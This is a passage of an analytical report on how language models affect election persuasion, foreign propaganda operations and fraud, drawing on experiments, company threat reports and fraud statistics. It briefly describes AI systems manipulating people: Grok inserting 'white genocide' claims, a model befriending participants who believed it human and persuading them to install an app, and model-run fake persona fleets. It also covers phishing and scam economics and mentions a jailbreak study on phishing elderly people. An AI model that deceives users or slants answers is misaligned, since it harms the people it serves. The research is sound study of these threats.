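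These penalties may encourage campaigns to hide their use of AI. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes research for an American association of political consultants in which an AI disclaimer made voters significantly more distrustful of a video. Some of the videos were real. A campaign that honestly labels its use of AI may therefore lose trust that it could have kept by saying nothing, unless somebody found out.

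### Where is the evidence from real elections?

Simon expects the difficulty of getting people's attention to limit persuasive AI "for good and ill". A health service that wants a chatbot to help people quit smoking faces the same obstacle, as does anyone who hopes to debunk conspiracy theories on a large scale. He adds that changing a view someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention.

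Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect outside experiments. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and treat the chatbot as a trusted source. He notes that in the American midterm elections of November 2026, only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of the spending. Republicans lost badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. He adds that known foreign influence operations using ChatGPT have mostly failed to find an audience.

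The reply rate is good evidence, and it agrees with the Wisconsin figures. The argument from the polls is much weaker. AI-generated advertisements are still advertisements, so we can infer little from their failure about conversations with chatbots. We also don't know how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and we can't detect a one-point effect in either direction using polls that miss by four points.

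In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also thinks AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals in the real world, but stresses how little anyone knows. He points out that persuasion includes building relationships and capturing attention, which experiments with a single conversation about a policy barely test.

Covert persuasion is also hard to observe, so an absence of known successes is weaker evidence than it would be for, say, a new kind of weapon. Javaid reports that the firms selling campaign chatbots say their clients don't want to go public, partly because nobody knows how voters will react. And the influence operations investigators catch may be the clumsier ones. But this argument could be used to explain away any lack of evidence. It is more convincing for small effects than for the dramatic ones some people fear, which would probably show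 up in polls or election results.

Small effects can still matter. Suppose a million people vote on a proposal and 300,000 of them use the same chatbot. If its owner shifts 1% of those users, or 3,000 people, from no to yes, the gap between the two sides changes by 6,000 votes. That is 0.6% of the total, enough to decide only a very close vote. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of the size they found could matter in a close election, but they expect the effect to be smaller in a prominent election, where people's opinions are firmer.

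### When voters ask the chatbot

The sceptics' case is weakest when voters bring up politics with a chatbot themselves, because then nobody has to win their attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in the Los Angeles mayoral primary who asked Claude for help stopping a Republican candidate. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that other voters used chatbots to research their ballots and choose candidates.

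Such requests are a tiny share of what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, people asked whom or what to vote for. By Election Day, the share of American conversations about elections or voting had risen to more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding when the vote was on a judge or a ballot measure.

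Velez and colleagues argue that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. That is plausible for a presidential race but less so for an obscure judge's election, because even an engaged voter may have no opinion about the judge.

A company that runs a chatbot can also reach far more people than any campaign can text. Six popular chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users combined in March 2025, according to figures that Chen and colleagues cite. A shift of 1 percentage point among 100 million users would be a million people, and the company wouldn't have to pay to find them. But it would risk being caught. In May 2025, Grok users who asked about subjects such as baseball got claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, which quickly made the news. Velez and colleagues think outside auditors could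 detect subtler efforts by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and watching for changes in its answers.

Their experiment did not test what happens when someone asks a biased chatbot how to vote. A company trying to influence that person wouldn't need to change the subject or limit itself to a sentence or two. The person might also read the answer minutes before filling in the ballot, leaving little time for its effect to fade.

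## What have propagandists done with language models?

Most propagandists don't own a popular chatbot, so they have to write their own material and find people to read it. Language models have made the writing much easier, but most of the operations that AI companies have caught still had very few readers.

### Which tasks do models make cheaper?

An influence operation has to choose stories, write and translate them, run the accounts that post them, and get noticed. This used to take a lot of people. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, had 400 people publishing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its peak during the 2016 US election. That is only two or three pieces each a week, so writing was probably not their whole job. They also ran 470 pages,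 groups and accounts.

Language models can help propagandists with every task except attracting attention. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues found in *Generative propaganda* (2025) that the people behind DC Weekly, a fake American news site, had a model score other outlets' articles for importance, presumably to decide which ones to use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a contractor with links to Russia who used Claude to turn material from the messaging app Telegram into Latin American Spanish for Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports on a group that used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts and decide how those accounts should engage with other people.

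Propagandists also use models to manage staff. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and then to score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire.

Many operators try to hide the signs of machine writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, probably in Russia, who sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid em dashes, the long dashes that many readers associate with AI. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, somebody had deleted the dashes, leaving the text garbled.

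A new account has no followers, however well written its posts are. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), a study by Google's threat researchers, explains that pro-Russian channels get round this by promoting one another, with established channels sending their followers to new ones. A newcomer with only a language model has no established channels to promote it.

### Is machine-written propaganda as persuasive?

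The first careful comparison used GPT-3, which is now an old model. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six short articles from covert campaigns that probably served Russia or Iran. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. The researchers gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each article, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three new articles on each topic.

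In December 2021, 8,221 Americans said whether they agreed with the main claims of four of the articles without reading anything. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims on those two topics.

| What participants read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
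| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of three articles from the better prompt | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates how persuasive GPT-3 was. The researchers used the survey results to identify the best article on each topic, and a propagandist wouldn't have those results when choosing what to publish. The highest of three scores also reflects some luck. The other rows show that GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the human propagandists' articles, and about equally persuasive after a little editing.

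The original articles contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 52.4% of readers thought they were well written. GPT-3's articles were rated at least as well written but were no more persuasive, which suggests that fluency is not what convinces people. The comparison is rough because the articles also differed in content, but it is one of the few between clumsy and smooth prose.

Wack and colleagues studied a real campaign, which used the site DC Weekly. The BBC, working with researchers at Clemson University, revealed in December 2023 that the site belonged to a Russian operation. Until 20 September that year, it had copied articles from other outlets almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date, the operators used a language model to rewrite the articles. The researchers could date the change because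 the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. One note contained a credit to GPT-3, and another contained an explanation that the article favoured Republicans, as instructed.

The researchers examined 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier earlier period. This is a little puzzling, because copying an article costs even less than having a model rewrite it. Wack and colleagues suggest that the model also saved time in choosing articles. It also widened the choice, because the operators could now take a neutral report, or one in Russian, and give it the slant they wanted. Before, they had needed sources that already had that slant. But other things, such as the number of staff, may have changed at the same time.

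To see whether quality suffered, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main point. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance, and readers found the website equally credible with either set.

The site's main purpose was probably to plant a handful of invented stories, such as one that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. The thousands of ordinary articles around it made DC Weekly look like a newspaper to anyone who followed a link. A steady flow of news used to be decent evidence that a site had a newsroom, and the operators used the model more to fake that evidence than to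 write persuasive arguments.

### How many people saw these campaigns?

Investigators often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. It measures how far an operation spread but doesn't measure whether anyone believed it. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform, and nobody outside it notices. A Category 2 operation is on several platforms but doesn't spread further. A Category 3 operation has reached several real communities on several platforms, and a Category 4 operation has been carried by mainstream media.

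The cases below come from the Anthropic and OpenAI reports already mentioned and from two more OpenAI reports, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026).

| Operation | Use of the model | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign on US trade policy | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement | 2 |
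| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | A fake news site and about 1,000 fake accounts | No sign of real communities | 2 |
| Fake think tank promoted from Russia | Posts and replies | Few views, but linked Telegram channels had 10,000–20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Rybar, a Russian network | Batches of short posts | 57 to over 150,000 views a post | High 3 |
| Russian campaign in Africa | Commentary, often under the name of an invented academic | Few social media followers, but articles on real news sites | Low 4 |
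| Russian-run radio station in the Central African Republic | Scripts and posts | Daily FM broadcasts | 4 |

The French agency's network published nearly 9,000 articles in about 20 languages without attracting readers, though it might have found some later if Anthropic had not stopped the operation early. It rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences, apparently to suit whoever was paying. Its sites once published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

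One of Rybar's operators had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most popular, on an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, while the least popular, on an account with 827, got 57. This is close to an experiment because the same model wrote both posts from the same prompt, so the difference in followers explains the gap in views much better than the difference in wording. Although the gap is very large, six posts are a tiny sample, and some of the followers may be fake.

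The two campaigns in Category 4 reached people through outlets that already had an audience. The African commentary appeared on established news sites under the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. In the Central African Republic, the operators already had a radio station, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner had set up in 2017.

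AI companies catch only the operators who use their models, and perhaps only the more careless of those. They may also like to report that they stopped a campaign before it had much effect. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The campaign apparently went ahead without it. The user's reports on such operations mentioned Chinese models running on the operators' own computers, where no American company could observe them. But this campaign flopped too. OpenAI found a YouTube channel on which no version of its video had more than four views.

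A campaign against one person can succeed even if nobody else pays attention to it, so views are a poor measure of its success. The same user described posting a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for a living Chinese dissident, and provoking another dissident into arguments in order to report his replies to X.

### What did Russia do before the 2026 midterms?

A Russian network called Storm-1516 made the false accusation against James Talarico that some chatbots repeated. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) says the network also attacked Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Troy Jackson in Maine during the last two weeks of the campaign. YAC News is an activist site, but much of its account relies on government documents and named researchers. For Brown and Jackson, the network used synthetic voices to dub new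 words over real local news broadcasts. Both television stations said the claims were false.

Clemson researchers had first noticed the network in late 2023, and Microsoft named it. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference, counted 77 of its operations between August 2023 and March 2025. In each, a throwaway account or a paid stranger posing as a witness posted the fake, then websites made to look like news outlets reported it, and then Russian state media, embassies and allied networks spread it.

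Another Russian operation, known as Overload or Matryoshka, was active at the same time. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, says that the operation posted apparently AI-generated videos about Democratic Senate candidates on X and Bluesky. Some imitated CNN, the BBC or the Times. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that the operation also emails its own fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate. Perhaps it hopes that a debunking will bring the fakes more viewers.

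US intelligence agencies concluded that the Kremlin had authorised a campaign to widen divisions among Americans. Officials told the Times in September that it seemed less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones, and that they had no evidence of attempts to tamper with voting equipment. A month later, NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) described more fakes but familiar tactics. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, called it "a carnival". These judgements describe Russia's activity and don't estimate how many votes it changed. The Talarico video's 850,000 views in a day show that one fake can spread widely, but many of those viewers may have disbelieved it, lived outside Texas or already decided how to vote.

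### What does text do that fake video doesn't?

Storm-1516 is a poor example of the danger of fluent text because it mainly produces videos. A written accusation from an unknown account is only a stranger's word, and good prose can at most suggest that the stranger is a competent writer. A video seems to show the former pupil himself, or a newsreader whom local viewers recognise.

The video needs supporting text, including a script and reports on fake news sites that make it look like an established story. According to YAC News, the US Treasury found in December 2024 that Russian military intelligence had paid a Moscow think tank to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news websites. A language model can write the reports for all of these sites in minutes.

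Neither synthetic video nor language models were indispensable to the network. Storm-1516 has repeatedly hired West African migrants living in St Petersburg to act in its videos. It could still hire actors if it had no synthetic video, but it couldn't easily make a real newsreader appear to say what it wanted. DC Weekly used to fill its pages with copied articles and could do so again, though investigators can trace these more easily than generated ones.

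Fear of fake video may also distort how people think about AI propaganda. *Generative Propaganda* draws on interviews with fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and with political consultants, influencers and other creators in India. It found that the idea of "deepfakes", realistic fake videos or recordings of real people, had too much influence on what the interviewees in Taiwan expected and prepared for. The creators in India mostly wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them, and often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble.

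### Fake people in real discussions

A fake account with no followers can still find readers by replying to people who are already talking. The best-known test of this took place on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 comments there written by language models. Some of the accounts adopted false identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second model first guessed the original poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

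In a draft summary, the researchers reported that the comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did, and that no user had raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Members objected that they had never agreed to take part, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The result therefore never went through peer review, and it has other weaknesses. The researchers did not randomly assign people to human or machine comments, so the two groups of comments may have answered different sorts of posts. People also come to this forum to hear opposing arguments, which makes them easier to persuade than most, and some users may have had suspicions they didn't voice. Still, the experiment shows that invented people can join a real discussion for months and win arguments there. It also shows that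 a persona can support an argument with personal claims that, like obscure statistics, readers can't check. Many readers would feel rude asking a stranger whether they are really a trauma counsellor.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warn of fleets of such personas run by language models. Each persona could keep its own history and style, remember earlier conversations and join communities where it would fit in. With little human supervision, the fleet could pursue a common goal, test different messages and repeat the ones that worked.

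Their main worry is false consensus. Suppose ten residents discuss a new housing scheme online, with seven for it and three against. If one opponent adds 20 personas who also oppose it, apparent opposition rises from 30% to 77% (23 of 30 participants). The personas don't need to argue well as long as each passes for a separate person, because people reasonably give more weight to an opinion that many others seem to have reached independently.

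Parts of such a fleet already exist. The group that used Claude to run more than 100 accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. The platform aimed at Malaysia gave its accounts a "warm-up" period so that they would seem real before it used them. It also combined census data with millions of voter records to find sensitive issues of race, religion and royalty in all 222 constituencies. But its customers seem to have got inflated engagement figures more than conversations. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

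Other fleets have mostly interacted with their own content. In a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, most of the fake commenters were replying to articles that the operation had written. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. According to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*, Google's researchers reported seeing no breakthrough by influence operators in late 2025. A fleet that worked as Schroeder and colleagues describe would be harder to detect than these, so the known failures are limited evidence of how well it would work.

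### Was there ever a shortage of false stories?

Simon, Altay and Mercier would have predicted most of these failures. They argued in 2023 that false stories were never scarce, and that a small minority of people consume most online misinformation because it suits what they already think. Producing more would therefore not make everyone else want it. They also thought better writing would not help much, because propagandists could already write convincing articles when they needed to. Simon and Altay made much the same argument in a 2025 essay, after a year of elections in which many people had expected AI to do great damage.

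The Internet Research Agency's reach supports their case. Its content reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users without language models, far more than any campaign in the table is known to have reached. CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* describes a later Russian campaign, Doppelganger. Meta called it the most aggressively persistent campaign the company had seen since 2017, but Meta's analysts had not seen real users do much to spread the fake news outlets that used AI.

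Language models make posts cheap to write, but an operation still needs many accounts to reach a large audience. At 57 views each, it would need about 2,600 posts to match the 150,000 views of Rybar's most successful one. A model could write them for a few dollars, but if they all came from one account, they would keep reaching the same few hundred followers. The operation would therefore need thousands of accounts that look real, and platforms remove such accounts. The user said platforms took down almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within days.

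The argument about demand is weaker where propagandists already have an audience. Anthropic found people working for Russian state media who used Claude to do the work of a team of editors, and their output went straight to broadcasters and popular channels. Writing and translating had limited how much one employee there could produce. Saving that labor helps a state that owns a radio station more than it helps an amateur who has no audience, contrary to the common fear that AI will let anyone run a propaganda operation.

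Lower costs may also bring in new suppliers. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI has made it cheap enough for many more firms to sell influence operations. The French agency and the Malaysian platform, which Anthropic traced to a technology company in Istanbul, fit that description. More firms will not necessarily mean more influence. A client can pay for 9,000 articles that nobody reads, and the firm has an incentive to report impressive numbers.

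A plan from the Rybar network suggests what operators still have to pay for. A member asked ChatGPT to edit the proposal, which was for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and organise large events as well as work online. The network's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, although the text would have cost almost nothing.

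## How do language models change fraud?

Language models may change fraud more than they have changed propaganda. Unlike propagandists, who need an audience, fraudsters can make a living from a few victims. The hard part is finding those victims, which used to take a lot of conversation that language models can now handle cheaply. Experiments suggest that the models do some of this work well, but nobody knows what share of fraud losses is due to AI.

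### Why did scammers write such bad emails?

Many people have received an email offering them a share of a fortune stuck in West Africa if they first pay some fees. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wondered why the senders didn't invent something more believable. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), he noted that 51% of the emails in one online collection said the money was in Nigeria and another 34% named some other West African country, although "Nigerian scam" was already a common phrase.

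Herley argues that the first email costs almost nothing to send, while every reply starts a long exchange that the scammer has to conduct. Most people who reply will realise it is a scam before they pay, and the time spent on them is wasted. An absurd story puts the sceptics off at the start. Herley thinks a more sensible email would bring in more replies and more victims, but less profit.

A simple formula shows why:

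profit per reply = (share who pay × average loss) − cost of the conversation.

The following figures are invented. If 0.5% of people who reply to a scam message end up paying, and they lose $2,000 on average, each reply brings in 0.005 × $2,000 = $10 on average. A conversation that costs $20 in labour therefore loses the scammer $10. If a language model can handle it for $0.50, the scammer makes $9.50.

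The cost of each conversation also affects which email is best to send. Suppose a crude email gets 100 replies and 5 of those people pay, while a plausible one gets 2,000 replies and 10 pay.

| | Crude email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 2,000 |
| Victims | 5 | 10 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $20 | $8,000 | −$20,000 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $0.50 | $9,950 | $19,000 |

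A scammer should send the crude email when each conversation costs $20 and the plausible one when it costs $0.50, and the switch doubles the number of victims. On this account, scammers could always have written better emails but had a good reason not to. If so, the cost of writing used to limit fraud through the replies, not the first message.

Herley also works out when it pays to pursue everyone. If a failed attempt costs C and a successful one makes a net gain of G, the condition is

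share of people who would pay > C ÷ (G + C).

If each victim loses $2,000 and each conversation costs the scammer $20, the scam breaks even when 1% of targets fall for it. At $0.50 per conversation, it breaks even at 0.025%, or one person in 4,000. If attempts cost nothing, even one victim makes the scam profitable, which is roughly the case with spam.

Cheaper conversations also help scammers keep going after repeated failures. In one of Herley's examples, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts will all fail. That would cost a scammer $20,000 at $20 per attempt, which might force them to give up, but only $500 at $0.50 per attempt.

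This is a theory about incentives, and Herley had no scammers' accounts to test it on. He also considers only one scammer at a time. If many more people take up scamming because conversation takes less effort, they will compete for the same victims, and people who get a plausible approach every day may become harder to fool.

### Do machine-written phishing emails work?

Phishing needs less conversation, because it can succeed with a single click. Finding out enough about each person to write something they will believe takes the most work.

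In 2024, Heiding and colleagues tested their automated tool on 101 people, most of them recruited around universities. They divided the participants into four groups and counted how many clicked the link.

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by the tool | 54% |
| The same, with human corrections | 56% |

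Each group had only about 25 people, so one more click would raise its click rate by 4 percentage points. The participants had also signed up to receive marketing emails, which probably made them more likely to click than most people. But the tool saved a great deal of labour. Researching four people and writing to them by hand took an average of 34 minutes per person, while the tool did the job for about four cents.

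Participants' explanations suggest that the research on the recipients mattered more than the prose. About 40% of those who got the tool's emails said the personal details made them trust the message, compared with about 20% of those who got the experts' email, which was the same for everyone in that group. Participants found the presentation of both equally trustworthy.

In a much larger test, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent fake phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. When a web search for an employee's address found public information, freely available language models used it to write a personalized email for about three cents.

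| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Same email for everyone, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Same email for everyone, written by GPT-4o | 3.7% |
| Personal email, written by models | 10.0% |
| Personal email, written by a researcher | 24.2% |

GPT-4o's general email did no better than the human-written one, so fluent machine writing alone gave no advantage. However, one email used a survey as its pretext and the other used a password reset.

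Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by a model almost triples the click rate, but this estimate is probably too high. Most people who got a general email had no public information online, and they may have differed from the others in many ways, such as how often they read their email. About 600 people who did have public information were also sent a general email, and roughly 6% of those who received it clicked. The click rate for personalised emails was less than twice that.

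The researcher who wrote emails by hand did far better than the models, although only 99 people received those emails. The researcher spent seven minutes on each one, five on research and two on writing. The experts in the 2024 experiment had no such advantage over the machine, but they wrote a single email for 25 people.

The people with the longest public profiles clicked on the models' personalized emails about half as often as everyone else. The models may have used the details less well when there were many of them, or people with a public role may be more careful.

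These click rates could be lower or higher than those in a real attack. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which should have made them more suspicious. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which a criminal couldn't do.

There is less evidence about older people. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a test in which 108 older volunteers in California received one to three machine-written phishing emails, and some clicked.

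A click is not yet money. To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks would lead to a payment and that each payment would be worth $136. An automated email with a 54% click rate would then bring in

0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.73,

and would cost about five cents, including a cent for the internet addresses that spammers have to keep replacing. With the 10% click rate from the German university, it would bring in about 32 cents, which is still six times the cost. The weak point is the 2.35%, which comes from legitimate online marketing because no good figure for fraud exists. At a 10% click rate, automated phishing would lose money if fewer than about 0.4% of clicks led to a payment.

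### Can a model keep up a false friendship?

Herley's argument best fits scams that take weeks of conversation. In "romance-baiting", a stranger starts a romance or friendship with someone online and eventually persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to write the messages.

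For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 scam insiders between 2022 and 2025, most of them trafficking survivors. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% only contacted people and won their trust, mainly by text and with the help of scripts. All 34 insiders interviewed since mid-2024 said ChatGPT was part of their daily work, where it was used to polish messages, draft replies and translate. Translation may matter most, because it lets someone who speaks only Chinese befriend someone who speaks only Portuguese.

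None of the insiders described a scam that a model ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model. This challenges the idea that machine conversation costs almost nothing. A group that forces people to work pays far less than $20 for a conversation, and weeks of messages use much more computing than a short chat. Gressel and colleagues expect automation to replace forced labour eventually, because models are getting cheaper and police are raiding the compounds.

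They also tested whether a model could do the trust-building. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages every day with two strangers, a human and a language model, believing that both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded ten participants (46%) and the humans persuaded four (18%). Participants also said they trusted the model more, and one called its company "almost addictive". They sent the model between 70% and 80% of their messages.

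Several participants described the model as attentive and a good listener. It always had time for them, while the human partners were university staff who talked to them as part of their job. A worker in a scam compound keeping up dozens of conversations may be no more attentive than the staff were.

However, the experiment was very small, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The human partners had only six hours of training, so they were probably less skilled than professional scammers. The human partners also recommended a puzzle app while the model recommended a productivity app, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. Participants had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so we can't tell whether they would have answered a stranger. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

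### How much fraud involves AI?

Three American sources give figures for 2025 that seem to conflict.

| Source | What it covers | Total losses | Part linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Internet crime that people reported | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
| Federal Trade Commission | Consumer fraud that people reported | $15.9 billion | Not separated in this total |
| Gallup | Scams that adults described in a survey | About $68 billion | 12% of scams |

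The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported an AI figure for the first time. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of its 1,008,597 complaints referred to AI. These made up 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses, with an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the AI losses came from investment scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts that share at $632 million, out of the $8.6 billion the center lists for investment scams overall.

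Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026) says that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, based its total on about 3 million reports, up from 2.6 million the year before. The $15.9 billion covers every kind of consumer fraud, so it doesn't measure losses to AI scams, and its growth doesn't show that AI is responsible. An FTC official attributed part of the increase to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Language models might have contributed to those losses, but so might cryptocurrency or a greater willingness to report.

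For Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), the polling company asked 5,173 adults whether a scammer had deceived them or someone in their household during 2025. It calculated the total as

5.8% of adults × 267 million adults × $4,371 average loss ≈ $68 billion.

The typical victim lost about $500, but a few very large losses push the average up. The estimate is therefore uncertain, ranging from $33 billion to $114 billion.

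Much of the gap between Gallup's total and the official ones comes from losses that victims never report to the government. Victims reported only 13% of the scams in the survey to the FTC or federal law enforcement. They reported 20% of losses of $2,000 or more but just 3% of those under $125, so official data over-represent expensive scams. Definitions also differ. The FBI's total includes crimes against companies, such as the $3 billion that businesses lost to fraudulent emails, while Gallup asked about individuals and left out most identity theft. The FTC also receives reports from other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's would count some losses twice.

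The AI figures differ because Gallup asked every victim directly whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake, while the FBI counted complaints that referred to AI. A victim who wasn't thinking about AI would have had little reason to mention it in a complaint. Gallup's 12% is also a share of scams, not of money lost, so we can't multiply it by $68 billion to calculate losses from scams that involved AI. It is based on 472 people and has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

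Some organisations try to correct the official figures for unreported crime. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Its estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's, so the correction adds no information about how much fraud involves AI. Even the overall total is very uncertain. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* cites an FTC estimate of $196 billion for a single year, nearly three times Gallup's estimate.

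### What can't victims know?

All the AI figures depend on what victims noticed. Gallup notes that victims may find AI hard to detect, and the FBI says its number could be too low. Someone may notice an odd-looking face on a video call, but readers do little better than chance at recognising machine-written text. The people whom the compound workers befriended with ChatGPT's help saw ordinary messages, so few of them would have had reason to report that AI was involved.

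People can also mistake a human scammer for a machine. One of Gallup's interviewees had posted online that two of her cats were missing. A caller who claimed to be from the sheriff's department put her through to a supposed vet, who charged her more than $780 for surgery. "Every question I asked, they had the perfect answer," she said. Someone who has read about AI scams might suspect a machine after a call like that, but a practised human can answer questions just as convincingly.

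Even with a complete record of the software every scammer uses, we couldn't work out how much fraud AI *causes*. If a scam worker has ChatGPT correct a message that would have fooled the victim anyway, the scam involves AI, but AI didn't cause the loss. If the worker could write to that victim in Portuguese only because of ChatGPT, the loss may well be due to AI. The share of fraud that involves language models could therefore be far above 12% while the share they cause is below it.

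Many scams also need very little writing. Another interviewee's father lost money on a day when he was paying his staff. He received an email, apparently from an employee, asking him to pay their wages into a different account, and he was so busy that he did it at once. Anyone could have written that email, and it seems to have worked because of its timing. The largest group of scams in Gallup's survey, 17%, started with a purchase on a website, where there may be no conversation. A model can write the website, but its ability to hold conversations makes no difference to a scam that doesn't involve any.

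### Are cloned voices and faces a bigger danger?

A caller who sounds like someone's daughter doesn't need a good argument, because the listener already trusts the daughter. The FBI warns of cloned voices, forged identity documents and fake videos of relatives or public figures, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). We can't tell from the headline figures how much of the harm comes from cloning and how much from text, because Gallup asked about "AI or a deepfake" in one question and the FBI's $893 million covers anything that victims described as AI.

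Impostors in Gallup's survey most often posed as technical support workers (19%), bank employees (15%) and people in government, politics or law enforcement (14%). Most impostors in the survey didn't need to clone a voice, because few victims know what the staff of their bank, for example, sound like. The FTC reports that impostors of all kinds took $3.5 billion in 2025. Some of the costliest scams began with a false security alert, after which the caller persuaded the victim to move their money to "protect" it. The caller needs a convincing story and an answer to each objection, and a language model can supply both.

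Ordinary synthetic speech may therefore matter more than voice cloning. Phone calls were the main channel in 21% of the scams in Gallup's survey, slightly ahead of text messages and email. A program needs a generated voice to make those calls, and with one it would lower the cost of phone conversations as it does for written ones.

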